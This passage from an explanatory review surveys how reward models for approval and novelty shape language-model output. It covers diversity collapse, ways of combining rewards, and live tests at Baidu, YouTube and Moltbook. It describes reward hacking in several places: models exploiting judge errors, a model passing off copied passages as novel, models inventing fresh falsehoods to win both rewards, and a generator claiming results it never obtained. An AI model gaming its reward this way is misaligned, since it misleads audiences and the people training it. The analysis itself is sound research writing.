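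Comparing drafts within a batch is the easiest method to run because it needs no archive, but it misses repetition across batches. Suppose a model chooses among 30 equally likely events and writes eight drafts each morning. Any two drafts will differ 29 times in 30, so the model earns 97% of the highest possible diversity score. Yet if it posts one draft a day, the audience will see each event about once a month indefinitely.

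Comparing new ideas with past ones penalizes those repeats if the archive goes back far enough. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that novelty search can go in cycles when the archive is too small for the space of possible outputs. Lehman and Stanley limited their archive to 250 entries, overwriting the oldest, and novelty search still solved their hard maze in all 40 runs. Ideas can differ in many more ways than stopping places in a maze, so this result may not carry over. An archive may also leave out what the audience has seen elsewhere, so a street party may be a new idea for the model but a familiar one to the neighbours.

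Showing that nobody has had an idea before requires comparing it with existing ideas, which takes a lot of resources. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) uses embeddings to measure the variety of 45,000 research ideas but searches for earlier work on only 900 of them. A training run that scores thousands of drafts would have to check a small sample or use a proxy for novelty.

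### Why language models repeat themselves

Language models need a reward for novelty because their answers are unusually alike. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 four separate times where to shop first for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" each time.

Varying the starting point doesn't prevent repetition. Artiles and colleagues ran their art program from many different pairs of concepts and found that 59% of the concepts GPT-4o added in one run also appeared in its other runs. When they let it use any concept instead of a fixed list of 3,500, the figure was 74%, though they had to count near-synonyms as repeats. Over 200 rounds, the unrestricted version stopped broadening its range after about 25.

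Training for quality is one cause. Zhou, Liang and colleagues explain why in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025). If several answers are equally good, a reward for quality is the same whether the model always gives one of them or uses them all. Nothing in the reward protects the others, and any answer that gets ahead by chance tends to stay ahead. The remedy they analyse adds a term for difference:

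J = average quality + λ × average difference between two outputs

Suppose a quiz and a soup swap both have a quality of 1, and any two different events have a difference of 1. A model that always proposes the quiz gets J = 1. A model that proposes each event half the time gets J = 1 + 0.5λ, because two of its drafts differ half the time. With λ = 0.2, J is 1.1.

The weight λ has to be small. Suppose there is also a worthless event with a quality of 0. The best policy never proposes it at λ = 0.2, but proposes it one time in six at λ = 2, purely because it is different. Zhou and colleagues prove that, below a certain weight, the best policy uses every kind of good answer and no bad ones. Their proof assumes that the reward identifies good answers correctly, but likes do not do this.

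### Training for quality and diversity together

Li and colleagues' method, Darling, multiplies the two rewards:

reward = quality × share of the other drafts that mean something different

Suppose a model writes four drafts, two of them quizzes. Each quiz differs from two of the other three drafts, so a quiz with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. A soup swap with a quality of 0.7 differs from all three other drafts and earns 0.7. A draft with a quality of 0 earns nothing, however different it is. Darling uses a classifier trained on human judgments to decide whether two drafts mean the same thing. This avoids some of the faults of raw embedding distance.

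The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chats, using a reward model to score quality. Other language models judged the outputs on the chat and story benchmarks.

| Model and training | Distinct answers per prompt | Chat win rate | Story-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
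| 70 billion parameters, before | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1,261 |
| Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1,531 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the smaller model's variety. Darling restored it and also produced better answers, probably because a model that keeps trying different answers during training finds more good ones. The count of distinct answers is not fully independent of the training, since the benchmark's classifier and the one used in training learned from the same human judgments. In the wallet example, the trained model recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, although both would lead a shopper to the same website.

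Zhou and colleagues' training method, EVOL-RL, uses no answer key or human judgments. The model answers a maths problem many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Answers that match it score between 0.5 and 1, and the others score between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, answers score higher when their reasoning is less similar to the rest, but a minority answer can never outscore a majority one, however novel its reasoning.

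The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, and tested it on the 2025 problems.

| Training | Solved on one try | Solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote only | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

Rewarding agreement alone left the model with fewer ways to reach a right answer than it had before training. EVOL-RL more than reversed this loss. Most of the gain came from two changes that keep the model's word choices varied and let rare good answers gain probability faster, and the rest came from the novelty reward. Removing the novelty reward hurt more when the model trained on a different set of problems, lowering the one-try score from 16.1% to 11.1%.

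A majority vote is a little like an audience's approval, but here the voters are copies of the model and every problem has a right answer. Both methods measure novelty only within a batch, so neither experiment tested whether a model can keep finding new ideas for months.

### Asking a model what is interesting

A language model can judge whether the difference between two ideas matters, which a distance measure can't do. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune used this ability in OMNI (2023), a system that chooses training tasks for a game-playing agent. It asks a language model which tasks would be interestingly new, given what the agent can already do. Trivial variations on old tasks, such as fetching a blue ball instead of a red one, therefore get little attention. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen only for how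 fast the agent was improving at them.

The objection is that the model's opinion is another proxy for what people find interesting. People call many different things interesting, and a language model has learned an average of what they have written. Artiles and colleagues accept that such models can usefully judge what people find interesting in fields with checkable results, but argue that in art their training draws them towards familiar patterns. A policy trained to maximise the judge's score would also learn to exploit the judge's errors, as Corbitt's headline-writing model did with predicted upvotes.

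Ono Filho's *Interrupting the Loop* describes one such mistake. He let a model write continuously and interrupted it every few hundred words with one of four stock sentences, always in the same order. The model learned to respond by copying its own earlier passages. At the usual intervals, between 65% and 80% of the passages after an interruption were mostly word-for-word repeats. A second language model judged each passage after reading only the few hundred words before it, and scored the repeats as surprising and as making clever connections.

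A history-based novelty score would have given those repeats almost nothing, since each closely matched an earlier entry in the archive. The judge could reject the random nouns that score high on embedding distance. *The Value of Not Knowing* combines a language-model judge, embedding distances and word counts for this reason. A trainer could do the same by rewarding a draft only when the judge rates it interesting and the archive contains nothing similar, although a pirate-voiced quiz might still pass both tests.

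## What happens when approval and novelty are rewarded together?

Rewarding approval and novelty together can keep a model's output varied and people clicking, but it does nothing to keep the output true. There is very little direct evidence. In the closest live test, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, 2026) rewarded a model at the Chinese internet company Baidu for predicted clicks and for novelty, and clicks rose. But the model only rewrote headlines for existing articles. No published experiment appears to have trained a generator of open-ended ideas on both rewards over many rounds with a real audience.

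### Why a bigger novelty reward doesn't remove a false claim

The simplest way to combine the rewards is to add them:

reward = approval + λ × novelty

The weight λ sets how much novelty counts. Suppose a model has three drafts for tomorrow's neighbourhood post, each with invented approval and novelty scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

- Another street quiz, which is sound but familiar, has an approval of 0.70 and a novelty of 0.10.
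- An evening walk to listen for owls, which is sound and unusual, has an approval of 0.55 and a novelty of 0.50.
- A "last ever" street party, based on the false claim that the council is about to ban them, has an approval of 0.75 and a novelty of 0.60.

| λ | Quiz | Owl walk | False ban story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.375 | 0.7375 | 0.7375 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.35 |

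The owl walk scores 0.15 lower than the quiz on approval and 0.40 higher on novelty, so it overtakes the quiz once λ exceeds 0.15 / 0.40, or 0.375. The false story still wins at every λ from zero up, because it beats both sound ideas on both measures. A designer who compared only the quiz and the owl walk would wrongly think the problem solved. The false story would also win under any other formula in which the reward rises with both approval and novelty.

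Real audiences can produce this pattern. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false news on Twitter was newer to readers and more widely shared than true news.

Only a separate test of truth removes the false story. For his Hacker News titles, Corbitt set the reward to zero when the story didn't support the title. The same rule would work here if the judge could check the claim about the council. The false story would score 0, and the choice between the quiz and the walk would then depend on λ.

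A fixed penalty also works if it is large enough, but a higher λ requires a larger penalty. With no novelty reward, a penalty just above 0.05 puts the quiz ahead of the false story. At λ = 1, the penalty has to exceed 0.30 to put the owl walk ahead. If a designer increases the novelty weight without increasing the penalty, ideas with false claims can rank first again.

### Four ways to combine the rewards

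When the two measures are added, an idea can make up for a low score on one with a high score on the other. At λ = 1, gibberish with an approval of 0.02 and a novelty of 1 scores 1.02, well above the quiz. Adding the measures also requires them to have comparable scales. If likes per viewer range from 0.05 to 0.15 while novelty ranges from 0 to 1, a small difference in novelty can outweigh the whole range of likes. Li and colleagues multiplied the rewards in their Darling method for this reason.

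Multiplying approval by novelty gives the gibberish 0.02 × 1, or 0.02, which is too low to win. Scaling either measure by ten doesn't change the order of the ideas. The product favours ideas that do fairly well on both measures and scores good but familiar ones low, with only 0.07 for the quiz. An idea that few people like can still win if it is novel enough. One with an approval of 0.30 and a novelty of 0.95 scores 0.285, slightly more than the owl walk's 0.275. Approval scores must be zero or above for the formula to work. If a bad draft has an approval of −1, it scores lower when it is original than when it is a copy.

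A third option is to set a minimum level of approval and reward novelty only above it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this rule to choose training examples. A reward model scores several answers to the same prompt. Training then makes the most unusual answer above the threshold more likely, and the least unusual answer below the threshold less likely. Once an answer passes the threshold, a higher approval score earns it no extra credit.

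*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) restores some of that credit. It sets a separate threshold for each prompt and gives drafts above it a quality bonus and a diversity reward. Drafts below the threshold get no diversity reward, but the model can still learn from their quality scores.

Raising the minimum approval is a poor way to exclude the false story. All three drafts qualify at a minimum of 0.5. A minimum of 0.6 excludes the owl walk but not the false story. Any minimum high enough to exclude the false story would also exclude both sound ideas.

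The last option is to have ideas compete for approval only within their own niche, as in quality-diversity search. This protects ideas with a small following, such as the chess lesson for two people. Botto protects unfamiliar pictures in a similar way by reserving places for them, without defining niches. The false story would still win its niche, whatever that was. If the owl walk were in the same niche, perhaps "outdoor events in the evening", it would be eliminated.

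| Rule | Quiz | Owl walk | False ban story | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with λ = 1 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.35 | Great strength on either measure |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.275 | 0.45 | Fair results on both |
| Novelty, if approval is at least 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | The most unusual acceptable idea |
| Approval contests within niches | Wins if alone in its niche | Wins if alone in its niche | Always wins its niche | The best-liked idea of each kind |

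Li and colleagues compared these rules, using language models as the judges. On their smaller model, the threshold method from *Diverse Preference Optimization* kept 4.34 distinct answers per prompt, more than training on quality alone but fewer than the product rule. It won 43.5% of chat comparisons, less than either of those methods. The threshold method also used a different training algorithm, so the gap can't be attributed to the combination rule alone.

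### Which reward hacking does novelty stop?

A novelty reward measured against an archive stops a model from repeatedly earning full reward for the same output. If the false ban story goes out on Monday and the model repeats it on Tuesday, the story's novelty is 0 and its reward at λ = 1 falls from 1.35 to 0.75, below the quiz and the owl walk. Corbitt's layoffs headline would also have lost its novelty reward after one use, although with a small λ its enormous predicted score would still have ranked it first.

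On Wednesday, though, the model can claim that the council plans to fine people for hanging bunting. This rumour is new, so it can earn 1.35 again. Training then favours a model that invents a different falsehood each time. Invented posts, unlike true ones, are not limited by what the council does.

Varied falsehoods are also harder to catch than the same headline repeated on every story. A sample of them looks healthily varied, so a reader has to check the facts to find the problem.

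Models can hack novelty rewards too. *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that a model can exploit a reward for diversity alone by giving answers that are irrelevant, malformed, too long or different only on the surface. Its method therefore subtracts points for excessive length, replying in the wrong language and formatting errors, but these penalties cover only the exploits its designers anticipated.

Ideas can also repeat even when their wording differs. *REI* (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to recommender systems, with software scoring the proposals in place of an audience. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrated the proposals on a few families of methods. The paper's example is a change to the formula that a recommender minimizes in training, which can raise the test score immediately. Giving each user several separate interest profiles might help only after further work,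 so it scores lower at first. A novelty score that compares sentences could rate a hundred adjustments to the training formula as new, so preventing this kind of narrowing requires a score that compares approaches.

### Baidu's headlines

Chen and colleagues built their headline writer for a feed with more than 100 million daily users. They trained a Chinese language model with 14 billion parameters on 30,000 examples to write several headlines for an article at once. They then trained a reward model on 8 million pairs of headlines in which one had drawn a significantly higher click-through rate. The reward model's inputs included features such as length and the amount of punctuation, because these also affect clicks.

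The reward for a set of headlines was a weighted sum:

reward = average of (predicted clicks + λ₁ × length score + λ₂ × faithfulness + λ₃ × novelty) + diversity bonus

Another model scored faithfulness, giving 1 to a headline that was safe and matched the facts and a penalty to one that wasn't safe or didn't match them. The researchers also capped the predicted-click score, which means a large enough penalty will outweigh any number of predicted clicks.

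Novelty was the number of single-character changes needed to turn the editor's original headline into the new one, divided by the length of the longer headline. The archive for each article therefore held only the original headline. This measure rewards new wording, which suits headlines because the facts should stay the same, but it would also reward an idea generator for rewording an old idea.

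The diversity bonus depended on the characters that all the headlines in a set had in common:

overlap = characters that every headline uses / characters that any headline uses

Less overlap meant a larger bonus, but the formula has a loophole. If three of four headlines are identical and the fourth shares no characters with them, no character appears in all four, so the overlap is zero and the set earns the full bonus.

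Chen and colleagues also argue that their training algorithm encourages variety by itself, because it compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs in the same group. But Walter, the prototype that writes social media posts, was trained with the same kind of comparison and still ended up writing identical drafts, so a separate diversity reward is probably necessary.

Once the headline generator was trained, software tested its headlines against the editor's title on real readers. It showed each one in proportion to its estimated chance of being the best and dropped those that were clearly doing worse. Once there was enough data, another model chose a headline for each reader. The whole system raised the click-through rate by 2.57% and the time people spent by 0.87%.

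Those figures include the effect of choosing a headline for each reader, so they don't show how much the novelty and diversity rewards contributed. They also measure engagement rather than approval. Still, a model trained partly on novelty attracted more clicks from a real audience, which is some evidence that novelty doesn't have to reduce engagement.

The writer itself trained offline on past clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that was trained repeatedly on live reactions instead. It suggests searches on the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and engineers updated its model every day with rewards based on clicks. In a ten-day test, daily updates raised the click-through rate compared with an unchanged model. The test was long enough to show that fresh reactions help, but a slow loss of variety or a change in shoppers' tastes could easily take longer to appear.

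### New interests on YouTube

A platform that recommends videos based on what people have already watched tends to keep showing them the same subjects. Researchers at YouTube and Google DeepMind tried to widen viewers' interests on a short-video platform with billions of users (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*).

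Their system sorts videos into groups by subject. A version of Google's Gemini model takes two subjects that a viewer has watched and proposes a new one. An ordinary recommender then picks videos on that subject. The researchers trained Gemini on fewer than 8,000 examples of people moving from one interest to another. They did not use many more because the model already repeated its training examples about 40% of the time. A larger set taken from viewing histories could also have reinforced the platform's old patterns.

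The proposals were novel but sometimes had no sensible connection to what the viewer liked. To improve them, the researchers collected clicks, viewing time and other reactions to the model's own proposals. They trained a reward model on these reactions and used it to train the proposal model by reinforcement learning.

Every attempt failed quickly. After 5,000 steps, the share of proposals in the correct format had fallen from over 99% to 2%. The model was also repeatedly proposing words that earned high rewards, including "cat", "toys" and "BTS" (a Korean pop group).

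The reward model predicted only what viewers would like, so this tested approval without a novelty reward. It shows that a model prepared for novelty can lose it once training rewards only approval. A novelty reward might have stopped the model from proposing cats over and over. It wouldn't have fixed the format, and might have made it worse, because a garbled proposal can look very different from earlier ones.

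The researchers then used a separate model for each aim. The proposal model, which was not trained on approval, produced five times as many proposals as the platform needed. They ran it at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. A selector trained on viewers' reactions then chose the best proposals. For example, among people who watched videos about dogs and about photography and visual effects, wildlife documentaries had drawn better reactions than boats.

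In live tests, viewers reacted better to the selected videos than to those from the proposal model alone and finished more of them. They also engaged with a wider range of subjects. Selecting for approval slightly reduced the share of recommendations on subjects new to the viewer, but that share was still higher than for any of the platform's other recommenders in the comparison.

This approach may have limits. A selector trained for much longer pleased viewers less, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting, or learning the quirks of its training data. The most active viewers also broadened their interests the most, possibly because they supplied more of the reactions that the selector learned from. An idea generator built this way could likewise serve its most enthusiastic followers best.

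On this platform, novelty meant new to one viewer, and every subject and video already existed. An idea generator could divide the work the same way, with one model writing freely and another choosing for approval. The first model would not be trained on approval, so its training would not reward flattery or invented scandals. But if it happened to write the false ban story, the second model would pick it.

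*Breaking the Loop* (2026) also tests this trade-off live, comparing six ways of bringing newer or less familiar music to the YouTube Music homepage, plus one combination of methods. Each ran for two weeks with millions of daily visitors. Every method improved some measures, such as listening to new releases or variety of artists, but worsened others.

Adding a component that estimates the recommender's uncertainty unexpectedly raised first-day engagement with new releases by 5.32%, even when the software didn't use the component's output to choose songs. The researchers couldn't fully explain this. A live test can therefore show a gain in novelty without showing that the intended mechanism caused it.

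### Agents on Moltbook

AI agents configured by people write all the posts on the social network Moltbook. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied 13.5 million posts and comments from the site's first months. Using distances between embeddings, they measured how much each agent's writing varied within a week and how far it was from the most similar writing by other agents.

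The agents were repetitive from the start. Among accounts active for eight weeks, posts by the same agent in a single week averaged only 0.49 apart, compared with 0.79 for posts by the same Reddit user. Two unrelated Reddit posts by different people are about 0.89 apart. The agents' variety also fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' did not. Agents also grew more like one another, though this trend was weaker.

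About 13% of the 30,076 regularly active agents ranked in the top fifth on both measures. To find out why, the researchers surveyed 53 owners and interviewed 11, some with highly varied agents and some with more typical ones. One owner, whose agent was more varied than almost 99% of the others, had been "looking for something weird to happen". Another said he didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned karma (the site's points) and nobody marked it as spam. His agent was less varied than three quarters of the rest. He was in effect rewarding only approval, though this is a single anecdote.

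The survey results were consistent with this. Among owners of the more varied agents, 69% listed originality as one of the three qualities they used to judge their agent, compared with 39% of the other owners. The two groups had only 35 and 18 people, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

Owners of varied agents intervened no more often than other owners, but they changed different things. Of those who had made a change, 39% had most recently altered the agent's model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the other owners. One man noticed that his agent, which wrote about affordable food, kept responding to the same things, so he widened its subject to finance. A novelty reward pushes a model to get more variety from what it already has, whereas these owners could also give an agent something new to write about.

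Owners who value originality may pay less attention to accuracy. Of the owners who chose originality, 52% also chose accuracy or usefulness, compared with 86% of those who didn't choose originality. Part of that gap arises because choosing originality used up one of an owner's three choices.

These results fit the idea that owners who valued novelty kept their agents from converging, but they don't prove it. The agents ran on different models, and an agent with a narrow task will vary less whatever its owner values. The researchers had also told several interviewees that their agents stood out, which may have encouraged them to talk about novelty. Nobody trained these agents on approval or novelty as part of the study.

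More distinctive agents tended to receive more replies than was usual for their community, with a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. So novelty and attention can go together, although these replies came from other agents, not people.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a bot on X, won a large human following by being strange, but its strangeness seems to have come from its training data rather than from rewards for approval and novelty. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, adapted one of Meta's Llama models using his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude. According to the online publication Pirate Wires, a coding error filled the training data with moments when something he said had made Claude refuse. The bot developed a crude, attention-seeking persona obsessed with an old internet shock picture.

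The account gained 8,000 followers in its first week in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. A fan created a cryptocurrency based on its jokes, and the currency reached a market value of $1.3 billion.

Nothing in the published accounts indicates that likes, replies or follower counts were used to train the bot. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, Ayrey said that he himself selects among possible continuations of the bot's text and steers towards "branches of novelty". He also holds back some posts, according to Pirate Wires.

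The audience did influence what the bot read. Cryptocurrency promoters sent it so many messages that Ayrey added a filter to limit its contact with them. His research lab later invited people to talk with the bot in a forum, as part of a project to train models on what he considers healthier material. Such conversations could be used as text in later training, but this would not reward the bot for how many people liked a post. Likes could affect Truth Terminal's output only through Ayrey, who could ignore them.

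## Are the ideas that win approval good ideas?

Ideas that win approval are not reliably good. In research, the best-studied case, experts' first ratings of ideas barely predicted how the projects turned out. Citations and experimental results take longer to obtain but are more closely linked to value. But nobody has carried out the ideas of the generators trained to win citations, and a generator trained on experimental results ended up proposing the same two ideas almost every time.

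### From first impressions to finished projects

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas by 49 language-technology researchers with ideas by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing where they came from. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

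Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When half of them picked the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study, 24 written by the agent and 19 by people. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They each wrote a short paper, spending 103 hours on average on the project. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing the source of the ideas.

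| Score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas dropped significantly more in score than the people's ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

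A fall in the average wouldn't by itself spoil a reward, because training depends on which ideas score higher than others. The correlations between early and late scores are more worrying. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the agent's ideas and 0.16 among the people's. For excitement, it was −0.32 among the agent's ideas, so proposals with higher excitement scores tended to lead to papers with lower ones. The samples are too small to rule out a modest positive link, and noisy ratings pull any correlation towards zero. But if the true link is close to zero, collecting more ratings would only measure first impressions more precisely.

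The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Another of the agent's ideas had impressed a reviewer because it called for recruiting native speakers of several languages as judges. The researcher who tested it used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human judges. Researchers dropped human evaluation from six of the agent's ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the main result.

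The size of the drop may not hold for other topics or newer models, because all the ideas were about prompting language models and current models are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results will probably still be hard to predict, since early ratings were a poor guide to people's ideas too.

Finding out how an idea turns out is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 for a typical project, excluding the cost of computing. In the earlier study, a review of a proposal cost $25.

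### Training on citations

Citations are an easier way to track what became of an idea, because other researchers have already supplied them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations to train a judge, then used the judge to train an idea generator.

They started with 2.1 million papers and paired those from the same subfield published around the same time, so that neither field nor age would explain the difference in citations. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the larger count. For example, they would drop a pair with 120 and 100 citations, because the difference is only about 17% of the larger count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

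The judge is a language model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, it saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of a judge with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. The trained judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data. In these tests, the winning paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, so the judge is probably less accurate on two drafts of similar quality.

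The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. A smaller version of the judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of four, an idea that beats two of the others earns 0.67. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, so this method can rank bad ideas against each other but can't show that they are all bad.

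Tong and colleagues trained generators on 4,000 such papers. Three other language models then voted on which of two ideas had more potential impact. The larger generator beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

This is less impressive because a control copy of the generator, trained against a judge that had never seen the citation pairs, still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against an ordinary language model's opinion. The citations added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 on source papers from later in 2025. The evaluation relied mainly on language models and nobody carried out the ideas, so it doesn't show whether the trained generator's ideas would earn more citations, or even work.

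### A test that avoids circular scoring

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, 2026) object that a judge trained on abstracts may learn to recognize impressive results or fashionable topics. They used a language model to extract the goal and proposed idea from each of about 100,000 papers in computer science and related fields, leaving out the results. They then sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more.

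The reward model predicts the class from the goal and the idea. It was right 48.0% of the time and within one class 90.6% of the time, while GPT-5 without special training was right 27.7% of the time. But each paper supplied only one idea for its own goal, so the reward model may still have partly learned which goals are popular.

If a reward model trains a generator and then grades it, a high grade shows only that training raised the reward. To reduce this circularity, Kale and colleagues trained the reward model on one half of the papers and the generator on the other half. They ran the final test on held-out papers, with three OpenAI models as graders. Each grader saw a research goal, the published paper's idea and the generated idea, and judged whether the generated idea was impactful compared with the published one.

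| Grader | Original model | After imitating published ideas | After training on predicted citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three graders favoured the generator trained on predicted citations. But the share of its ideas that counted as impactful ranged from 20% to 82% depending on the grader, so the percentages mean little by themselves.

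Separate graders also don't protect against biases that language models share, such as favoring technical detail. In one sample, an idea for detecting faked faces counted as impactful because it was concrete and detailed. The same text claimed "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although the system had not been built.

### Are citations better than likes?

Citations are themselves a form of popularity. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that citations can reflect a community's biases and the advantages of famous institutions. Researchers also find papers through other papers' reference lists, so an early lead in citations can grow, much as early leads did for songs in the Music Lab.

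Tong and colleagues checked some of these explanations. Citation training still improved their judges by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers were linked to the same academic, or when both were on closely related topics. It also improved the large judge's predictions of peer reviewers' scores, from 76.8% to 88.5%, and of online attention, from 78.1% to 86.3%. The researchers take this as evidence of a general scientific taste, but it could also mean that the judge has learned what attracts attention.

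Citations are still probably more informative about an idea's value than likes are, on average, even though some are careless and others are criticisms. They build up over years, when other people have had time to try the work. They are also harder to fake, because each one requires a paper rather than a click. And researchers have a reason to check a result before building on it, since they can lose months if it is wrong.

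Training gives up part of that advantage because the generator is rewarded within seconds, based on how often the judge predicts researchers will cite its abstract. Although the judge learned from a slow signal, the generator can exploit mistakes in its predictions, as with any other reward model.

### Removing the sales pitch

Persuasive wording can make a weak idea look strong. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage by having a language model rewrite each idea in plain words before scoring it. They told the model to remove promotional terms such as "revolutionary" and unsupported certainty without changing the scientific content.

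The researchers collected 2,000 ideas in response to 400 real research requests. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated all of them, and each rater's scores trained a separate reward model. For each rater, a generator with 8 billion parameters then learned to write ideas that the matching reward model scored highly. Its reward was:

reward = taste score of the rewritten idea − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

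Another model scores the original draft from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, which are faithfulness to the evidence, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each point below 4 takes 0.25 off the draft's taste score. For example, a draft with a taste score of 4.6 that gets 1 for faithfulness because it invents results, and full marks for everything else, loses 0.75 and ends up with 3.85. A draft with a taste score of 4.0 and full marks keeps its 4.0 and so scores higher. Gu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so they relied on these deductions to restrain the generator.

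The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and compared the results with those of the full system to see which parts mattered. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three language models that had rated the ideas, chose the winner of each comparison.

| Part removed | Wins for the full system, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 |
| Taste score | 51 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 |

The quality judge clearly helped. The evidence for neutral rewriting is weak, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 31 about one time in seven. The generator already had instructions to avoid promotional language, so the rewriter may have had little to remove.

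In a small test with people, two PhD researchers each compared 30 ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One preferred their own generator's ideas in 19 cases and the other in 17, and either result could be due to chance.

An idea can also be attractive but mistaken even when it is worded neutrally. Si and colleagues standardized the style of every proposal in 2024, and the reviewers' scores still failed to predict the outcomes. The promise to recruit native speakers, for example, would have sounded just as good in plain words.

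The ratings also raise doubts about using language models in place of researchers. A reward model trained on the ratings of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly predicted which of two ideas Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash preferred 91% of the time, but which one of the PhD researchers preferred only 46% of the time. Two people can't represent all researchers, and the reward models trained on people's ratings received less background information than those trained on models' ratings. Still, a vote among three language models, like those used to test the citation-trained generators, may not provide three independent opinions. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also warns that such judges vary by task and need checking against human ratings.

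### Experimental results as the reward

Ideas can be judged without anyone's opinion by running the experiments they propose. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built software that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns the result. They used it on two tasks with a numerical measure of success: training a small language model to solve maths problems, and training a small model within 25 minutes to predict text as well as possible.

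The researchers then trained an idea generator with 30 billion parameters on these results, scoring failed experiments as zero. On the maths problem, the average accuracy from its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best result in each round showed no clear improvement. On the text problem, two simple changes to the standard recipe made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end.

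A reward for average success can favour small changes over ambitious ideas even when every measurement is right. Suppose a small change runs 95% of the time and gives 50% accuracy when it does, while an ambitious idea runs 20% of the time and gives 70%. If failed runs score zero, their average rewards are 47.5 and 14, so training favours the small change, although a researcher looking for a breakthrough would want the ambitious idea. Si and colleagues found that ideas the generator had reasoned about at length failed more often, and that its reasoning grew shorter during training. They tried penalising similar ideas but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the first rounds.

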